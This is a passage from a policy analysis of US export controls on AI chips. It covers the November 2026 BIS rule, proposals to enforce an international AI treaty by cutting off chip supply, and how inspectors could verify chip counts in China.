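The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from these countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the buyers, models and quantities. When other companies need a licence, officials will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries.

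The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and controls on model weights. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, so it still has authority over chips made in Taiwan. BIS also made it harder for foundries to treat a chip as uncontrolled when its designer is in China or one of the five newly restricted countries.

### Competing to supply other countries

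The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted other countries to use American AI. The Diffusion Rule was meant to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump replaced the rule with a drive to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme through which groups of American companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. This would give American suppliers some state finance of the kind that helped Huawei sell networks.

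The drive has had its clearest success in the Gulf. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That limit equals about 119,000 H100s for each company, more than a hundred times what Huawei offered Egypt. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes that it will approve licences for the Emirates, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for preapproved companies.

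China has focused on openness and on countries that resent American conditions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and a year later Xi Jinping called for open-source development at China's main AI conference. Huawei bids for government projects. Shortly before the November rule, a commentary in Global Times (2026) argued that wider US controls would lead Asian countries to depend less on American technology and so create openings for Chinese chipmakers.

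### Do stricter rules push buyers towards China?

Global Times is right that buyers dislike uncertain supply. Some satellite customers switched to European makers for that reason, but those makers could meet the demand. Huawei may not be able to do the same for chip buyers, because its entire 2026 output would replace less than a third of the computing power that the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to rent abroad in 2027.

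The rule may even reduce Huawei's exports for a while. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more Ascends in China, where Huawei already has too few to meet demand. The Malaysian operators that lose these tenants would have to outbid companies such as DeepSeek to fill their data centers with Ascends, and many of their remaining customers would want Nvidia chips anyway.

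The strongest opposing argument concerns local companies and governments. An American cloud company can still bring Nvidia chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one and wait. That will annoy governments that want their own data centres instead of rented American ones. Huawei has been bidding for these projects, which are small enough for it to supply. A few such contracts would not threaten Nvidia's sales, but they would give Huawei local engineers and working installations to build on when it has more chips, as its 4G networks helped it sell 5G.

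The November rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effect on purchases. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own oversight. The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Malaysian government was already leaning towards Huawei in September, when exporters could still send Nvidia chips to Malaysia without a licence, though critics will probably blame the new licences if it does choose Huawei.

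## Proposals to enforce an AI agreement by withholding chips

The US government decides by itself which countries need a licence for advanced chips. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed using the same power to enforce an international agreement on AI. A state that refused to join, or joined and cheated, would lose its supply of chips. No such agreement is in force, so the proposals exist only as drafts and arguments, but earlier cut-offs help in judging them.

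### Four designs

Much of this work borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and restricts members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a counterpart for chips, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield would keep the controls narrow, and estimates that such chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The scheme would start with a registry in which companies such as Nvidia and TSMC recorded each transfer. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the last of four phases. Belfield thinks the agency would probably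 consist of US allies, without China.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways to check compliance with AI agreements in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The survey leaves out enforcement but describes two uses for export controls. Controls concentrate chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part in an agreement. And if strong controls and very strong security around model weights preserved America's lead, Washington might be able to govern the most advanced AI through domestic law instead of a treaty, at least for a while.

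A year later MIRI researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. The United States and China would lead the coalition together and accept the same limit. Only members could own or run AI chips or AI chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taiwan, whose legal status would complicate membership, could declare itself bound by the rules, as it does with the NPT.

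*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement and verification measures in eight proposals. Three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and only the MIRI draft would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing. The paper draws on these proposals to describe a regime that would by default deny any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members and would halt production at any factory that members cannot track.

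| Proposal | Who supplies the chips | Who judges compliance | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | International AI Agency, with member states deciding on readmission | The best AI chips in quantity, and the most advanced tools for making them |
| Scher and Thiergart | United States and its allies | Not covered | AI chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the United States and China | Council of those two countries, acting by consensus | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access |
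| Koopmanschap and Barten | The few companies that dominate each step | Not covered | All AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They think members could halt production because only a few factories matter, and they name three companies as the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. But CXMT now makes some in China. Members could cut off foreign parts to a factory there, but they could not order it to close.

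### The case for denial as a penalty

Withholding chips is non-violent, and a government that might hesitate to sabotage a data centre could more easily refuse an export licence. It also leaves members with stronger measures in reserve. The MIRI draft starts with export controls. If they failed, members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to unspecified ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project to build superintelligence.

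Members could also increase the pressure gradually, as American licensing rules already allow. They could first withhold only the newest chips, then restrict cloud access, and finally stop supplying parts and repairs for chipmaking machines.

The other attraction is that few suppliers would have to agree. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. He adds that a state cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling, because the best chips become outdated in a few years or even months.

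The last point is weaker than it looked in 2024. A stock of old chips will not keep a country at the frontier, but Huawei's stockpiles of memory and dies supplied it through the first years of the controls on them. Chinese factories also stockpiled lithography machines, which stay useful much longer than chips. Belfield judged smuggling relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's later central estimate of the amount smuggled exceeds a year of Huawei's production.

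A state could also break a training limit long before a chip cut-off had much effect. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, and 1% of that could perform as many operations in about 12 hours. An embargo imposed afterwards would limit only what the violator could do in later years.

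The threat therefore has to deter a state beforehand, because it cannot stop a violation already under way. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose not to propose this step because they wanted people to keep the benefits of today's AI.

### The case against

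China, the state that matters most to these proposals, is already under chip controls. It still has something to lose, because the Institute for Progress expected most of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. But that forecast included smuggled chips, which Washington is already trying to stop, and rented ones that it has since restricted. Washington would have to give China more access to chips before it could threaten to withdraw that access.

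Chinese officials may also think they have less to fear from a chip cutoff. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more computing power, but a government deciding whether to accept inspections may care more about having a secure supply of chips than about having the best ones.

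Withholding chips would encourage substitutes, as Chinese factories' switch to domestic tools suggests. Belfield lists this among the drawbacks of his plan, along with smuggling and research into training models with less computing power. He answers that existing export controls already create these incentives and that a home-grown supply chain is "years if not decades away". Research into training with less computing power is a particular problem for a treaty that limits computing operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state could do with one chip after two years what had taken nine, so Scher and colleagues would restrict the research as well.

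Nuclear trade offers a partial precedent for this penalty. India never joined the NPT. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada stopped helping it build power reactors, and the exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Indian engineers finished the reactor Canada had left incomplete and built more of the same type. The programme stayed small, and by the mid-2000s a uranium shortage kept its reactors running well below capacity. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main rule, although it had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. Denial seems to have held back India's nuclear power for three decades and pushed it to build its own reactors, but it did not bring India into the treaty.

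The suppliers would have a stake in the decisions they made. In Belfield's scheme, the United States would belong to the group that set the standards, sold the chips and decided when to readmit a rival. Belfield acknowledges that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia could resent this. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the council ordered a surprise inspection or changed policy. Each could also verify and enforce compliance in parallel with the other, so a penalty against either would in practice be the other's decision.

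It is also hard to see who would withhold chips from the United States if it broke the rules. Taiwan relies on American arms, and ASML needs American parts. China could retaliate against a penalty by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025, and enforcing the treaty could then lead to a trade war.

Sellers also have reasons to be lenient with a customer. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that American officials disagreed in November 2026 about how fast to tighten controls, and that President Trump told reporters he did not want to insult China just before visiting it. If a treaty left the penalty to one supplier's president, that president would face the same pressures.

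Finally, the threat of withholding chips could lose its force before a treaty is ready to use it. The IAEA agreed its model inspection rules in the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 technical ways to monitor or limit AI chips and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least developed. It cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, this work would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will be supplying most of China's AI chips by then.

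That would not end the leverage immediately. Huawei's output is likely to remain a small fraction of Nvidia's, so Beijing could still want foreign chips in the early 2030s if it wanted to compete at the frontier of AI. The threat of withholding them would last much longer against countries with no advanced chip industry, which are most of the world. Withholding chips therefore suits an agreement that China helps enforce better than one designed to coerce China. But if China stayed outside the agreement, Huawei could eventually supply the countries that the coalition had cut off.

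### How a treaty might answer these objections

A state is more likely to accept dependence on foreign chips if it trusts the supply. Belfield would let compliant states buy large numbers of the best chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. After the US reversals on H20 exports, buyers have little reason to trust American promises at the moment. A treaty could make supply more reliable by requiring several suppliers to honour the promise, or by holding a reserve. The IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose supply fails. Fuel can be stored for decades, but a reserve of AI chips would soon be out of date. Delivering more chips in advance would reassure the buyer, but it would also leave a state that broke the agreement with more chips to use.

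Limits that also bind the suppliers would deal with part of the complaint about fairness. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the MIRI draft would subject American companies to the same training limit as everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that this gives up the American lead in AI. The limit would also change the effect of withholding chips. If nobody may train a model that needs more than 10^24 operations, a member no longer needs tens of thousands of chips for training, but it does need chips to run existing models for its companies and public services. Losing access to new chips would then do gradual economic damage, which might not outweigh the attraction of a secret lead.

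Controls on chipmaking tools would make the threat to withhold chips last longer, because a country that cannot make its own chips has to keep buying them. Belfield includes only the most advanced equipment, while the MIRI draft covers machines for etching, testing and packaging as well as lithography. If members could buy the tools freely, a state could join, build its factories and then leave. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. If members could buy chips but not tools, the treaty would make their dependence on foreign chips permanent. China has spent more than a decade trying to avoid that dependence, and would probably refuse to join unless American and Taiwanese factories came under comparable restrictions.

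Penalties that end when a state complies are easier to design. Belfield says member states can reassess a state once it returns to compliance, and argues that this improves on existing controls, which offer China no such route. The contrast between ZTE, which gave in to get its suppliers back, and Huawei supports him, though these are only two cases. A treaty should therefore state in advance what a violator must do and how soon deliveries would resume. Long penalties would still cause lasting damage, since a government is unlikely to close the factories it built in the meantime.

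The remaining answer is to agree on limits before China becomes self-reliant. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer governments wait, and they set out a staged agreement that would begin with transparency measures. Ansari also thinks the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls is getting shorter. Acting early is in the suppliers' interest, but China may benefit from waiting, because each year of progress strengthens its negotiating position. Washington would have to offer Beijing something worth more than waiting, most obviously better chips or limits on American companies.

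### Where US-China talks on AI stand

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls on chips, according to four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

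The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but the White House gave no opening date. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents and then agree which ones justify a call. Experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive rules for AI.

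Chip controls were almost absent from the public record of the September summit. The Korea Times reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table", and that neither government's summary mentioned them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the silence strange, because Xi Jinping had regularly raised the subject with President Biden. He thinks Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. Officials may also have discussed the controls in private, or put them aside to protect a trade truce. Under that truce, Washington had agreed to hold off new technology curbs in return for steady supplies of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

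Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department released its November rule on remote access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Before the meeting, Bessent had said the dialogue should also cover best practices for testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, though Trump told Fox News that week that China might be able to buy Blackwells in two or three years. Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

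The two governments are therefore discussing AI risks separately from chips, while a treaty enforced by withholding chips would have to cover both. Washington would have to be willing to lift its controls in return for verified limits, which Greer ruled out for the September trade talks. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Chinese side did link chips to AI safety in 2024, but as a complaint. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

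## What inspectors could check in a self-sufficient chip industry

To verify that a rival is keeping to limits on AI, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips it has declared are doing what it says, and that it has no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits each task in two. For declared work, inspectors check that the chips really did it and that the rules allow it. For undeclared work, they look for unexplained use of known data centres and for data centres they have not been told about. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these four checks, so the system is only about as strong as that one.

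A self-sufficient chip industry matters most for the last check, because inspectors would have no full records outside China showing how many Huawei chips to look for. Inside a data centre, they could monitor Huawei's chips almost as well as Nvidia's.

The table sorts the main methods by whose help they need. Most of the readiness ratings come from Ansari and from Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a search for methods that could be working within about a year.

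| Method | Whose help it needs | Readiness | If chips, tools and software are all domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Foreign supplier | In use, but easy to forge | There are no exports to record |
| Chip registry starting at the foundry | Foreign supplier | Near-term | Only the state's own factories can start one |
| Location checks by signal delay | Foreign supplier | Near-term | The state's own chipmaker issues the keys |
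| Reporting functions built into chips | Foreign supplier | Needs years of research | Inspectors must trust the other side's chip |
| Inspectors at factories and data centres | Inspected state | Ready for data centres, nearly so for factories | Still works |
| Network taps and power sensors | Inspected state | Needs research | Still works, on any chip |
| Satellite images | Neither | In use, but weak for small sites | Still works |
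| Trade data on tools and materials | Neither | In use | Fades as domestic tools replace foreign ones |
| Intelligence | Neither | In use, reliability unknown | Still works, with fewer foreign sources |

### Methods that need the foreign supplier

The simplest method is to take a random sample of exported chips and compare the licence and invoice for each with the carrier's tracking data and the buyer's warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only slightly effective, because companies can forge documents and chips are hard to trace once distributors sell them to small resellers. When a chip travels from a Shanghai factory to a data centre in Inner Mongolia, all the paperwork belongs to companies under the inspected government's control.

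A registry would give each chip an identity at the foundry and record every transfer until the chip is destroyed. This is practical because few factories are involved. Ansari estimates that fewer than two dozen could make chips denser than 14 nanometres in 2023. A registry would also let inspectors ask to see particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A smuggled chip would be unlikely to get back in time. Chinese foundries could keep a registry too, but outsiders would have no separate record to compare it with. A factory could hide a batch by leaving it out, and inspectors would not know to ask for those chips.

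Location checks time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slower answer proves little, because anyone can add delay. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. A rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Beijing would not need to extract the key from a Huawei chip, because Huawei could hand it over.

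The most ambitious methods would rely on records produced by the chip itself. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job. An inspector could then trace how a developer trained a model without seeing the model's weights. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari notes that its designers meant the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. Security features also have a poor track record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020.

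Huawei has also announced similar security features, but an American inspector would have to consider that Huawei might have built a way around them. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about Nvidia, as Beijing's questions about the H20 suggest. Inspectors could in principle scan a chip and compare its circuits with a published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors would therefore lose less in this respect from separate industries than it first appears, because neither government fully trusts the other's chips now.

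### Methods that need the inspected state's consent

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips, compare serial numbers with the state's declaration and install cameras. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the declared chips were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

Inspectors also need to test that the machines run, because labels can be copied. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working copies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. These checks work as well on Chinese chips as on American ones, but checking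 a sample of declared chips can't reveal an undeclared one.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to start at the factories that make them. Ansari cites research suggesting that factory inspections need some further study but no fundamentally new technology. Counting wafers would not be enough, because the number of working chips also depends on the yield. Roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950, fit on a twelve-inch wafer. A 35% yield gives about 50 working dies per wafer, and a 50% yield gives 70. If a factory reported 35% when its true yield was 50%, an inspector who counted every wafer would still miss about 20 working dies on each. Inspectors would therefore need access to the area where the factory tests its dies. They could also count again at the packaging plants, because every finished AI chip has to pass through one.

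Baker and colleagues propose attaching separate devices to chips that inspectors cannot trust. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that the chips exchange, and analysts would look for traffic that did not fit the declared job. Power meters would show how hard the chips were working. If the chips used more electricity than the declared job needed, or the job took suspiciously long, the data centre might be running something else as well. Inspectors could also repeat a random part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results matched.

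These devices could go on an Ascend as easily as on an Nvidia chip, so they suit separate industries better than functions built into the chips. But they are not ready. The strongest taps would require engineers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and precise power measurements might take a sensor for each chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Each side would also want to examine the devices for hidden spying functions. Baker and colleagues suggest a single simple design, open to everyone and perhaps developed jointly.

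A separate software stack makes it harder for inspectors to repeat a training run. If they use Huawei's chips, they depend on hardware made by the inspected side. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware. For an Ascend developer, that could mean porting from CANN to CUDA, which takes as much work as porting in the other direction. Because of rounding, even an honest run would not match exactly. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheating developer could try to hide changes within that margin.

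Inspectors could interview engineers, and a treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations. Neither method requires new technology, and many people would know about a large project. For example, the papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors. But a state could assign a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI tools may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Whistleblowers would also have little protection if their own government did not keep its promises to them.

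### Methods that need neither

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but the building would need much more cooling equipment than is normal for its size. In the tests that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

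Those results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. A state could build underground or underwater, but Baker and colleagues note that this would involve specialist contractors, some of whom might reveal the site.

Infrared satellite images can show a building's heat, but detailed electricity records would have to come from the power company. China's main grid companies belong to the state, so in practice inspectors would need the government's consent to get these records. The records alone would not identify an AI data centre, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a steady 10 megawatts.

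Chip factories are much easier to find than small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could not secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Some of the evidence would come from foreign toolmakers, who know exactly which machines they sold to China. Public customs data do not show this. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of their home market in 2025, so most new machines still left a record abroad. Inspectors will gradually lose this evidence as the Chinese share rises.

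Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers whether or not a state buys foreign chips. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But a government that accuses a rival on secret evidence may be unable to show that evidence to other treaty members. Self-reliance would also leave agencies fewer people to ask, because fewer foreign suppliers and engineers would be in contact with Chinese factories.

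### How many chips could go uncounted

Suppose a state makes 1.6 million AI dies a year, the most that Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make in 2026, and outsiders' estimates of that total can be off by 30%. The outsiders could miss 480,000 dies, enough for 240,000 two-die chips. An error of 30% is plausible, since public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about half, though intelligence agencies may do better.

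Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half the speed of an H100, and a 910C at about 0.8 times. The uncounted chips would equal 120,000 H100s if they were 950s, or 192,000 if they were 910Cs. The next table is based on the lower figure, the H100 rating in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and again the assumption that chips run at half their rated speed when training. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the table's limits from four proposals.

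| Proposed limit | Who proposed it | What the uncounted chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues | Reach the limit in about 5 hours |
| No training run above 10^25 operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Reach the limit in about 2 days |
| No training run above 10^27 operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Reach the limit in about 6.5 months |
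| No more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites | Scher and colleagues | Exceed the limit 7,500 times over |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take four years to reach 10^24 operations, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues would let people keep that many unmonitored. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, the uncounted chips would reach the strictest limit, 10^24 operations, in about a day.

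Whether counting chips can work therefore depends largely on how high the limit is. The thousand H100s that could reach 10^24 operations in 23 days are equivalent to only 4,000 of the 1.6 million dies. To be sure that a state had hidden no more than that, outsiders would have to know its output to within 0.25%, which looks impossible without inspectors in the factories. With a limit of 10^27 operations, an error of 5% would leave about 20,000 H100-equivalents uncounted, and these would need more than three years to reach the limit. But the limit would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power, and uncounted chips would accumulate each year.

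Watching the factories from outside would not narrow the error much. At 50 working dies per wafer, the extra 480,000 dies would take 9,600 wafers a year. That is less than 2% of a year's output at the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis gave as SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The same production lines also make phone processors, and a satellite image can't show which chips a line is making.

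The finished chips would be harder to hide than to make. Even if they were as efficient as Nvidia's, they would draw about 120 megawatts, and Chinese chips would probably need more. A single site that large would be hard to conceal. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the state would need more than a dozen sites and would have to train a model across them. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, but the leading models are far larger. Inspectors could also count the memory the chips need, although Huawei appears to use a cheaper type in the 950PR, which makes that count less useful.

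American chips are hard to count too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace enough of the rest to leave roughly a million with unknown owners. That is more than in the example, but it is about 5% of the total and probably divided among many owners. If suppliers registered every new chip, the number of untraced chips would stop growing, while an uninspected domestic factory could add more each year.

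### What inspected nuclear industries suggest

Several countries with their own nuclear industries accept inspection. Japan enriches uranium under IAEA safeguards. Brazil developed its own centrifuges and in 2004 refused to let inspectors see them fully, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a procedure that hid much of the equipment but let inspectors check the flow of uranium. A chip factory could ask for similar terms, under which inspectors would count the wafers going in and the working dies coming out but not study the steps between.

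Nuclear inspectors cannot measure everything exactly either. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA makes up for this with cameras, seals and frequent visits, and a chip agency could do the same.

Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both countries built their missiles domestically, without depending on the other for parts. Chips would be harder to check at a factory gate than missiles, because a guard could miss hundreds of dies in a briefcase.

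Chips are also harder to police than nuclear material because they leave no radioactive residue. Inspectors can find traces of uranium on a swab long after someone has moved it. They can also look in the wrong place. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections focused on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to assess each country's nuclear activity as a whole.

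At known factories and data centres, the main obstacle to inspection is political. Inspectors could begin with counts, cameras and interviews, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Finding hidden chips is also a technical problem, because even a state that consents to inspections can keep some sites secret.

American chip controls make China less likely to consent to inspections. An inspection of SMIC could reveal its yields, its suppliers and the foreign machines it still depends on, information BIS would want when choosing its next targets. Beijing would have good reason to refuse if Washington ran both the controls and the inspections. A neutral agency that reported only totals might help, but China would have to trust it not to leak. Washington would also have to let someone inspect American data centres, which contain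 some of the most valuable secrets in AI.

### What to arrange before the industries separate

Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for new hardware features to be imposed on the industry until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Functions built into chips might not be widespread until the early 2030s, so even a short delay could make them useless for inspections. This deadline matters much less for network taps and power sensors, because they don't depend on who makes the chip. American and Chinese researchers could develop these together and test them at one data centre in each country before any treaty.

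Governments could also agree on a common format for chip serial numbers and registries, and Ansari recommends starting that work now. China could join a registry much more easily later if Huawei already numbered and recorded its chips in a compatible way, and adopting the format would not require Huawei to disclose anything yet.

The most urgent task is to preserve foreign suppliers' records. TSMC has records of the dies it made for Huawei's intermediaries. Memory makers know how many HBM stacks they shipped before the December 2024 controls, and toolmakers know which machines are in which Chinese factories. If China ever declared its chips and production lines, inspectors could use these records to test whether the declaration was plausible. South Africa offers a precedent. After it gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA used old operating records from the country's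 plants to check how much weapons-grade uranium they had made.

Suppliers could do this without China's agreement. But American rules require exporters to keep records for only five years, so they no longer have to keep those for machines they shipped to China before late 2021.
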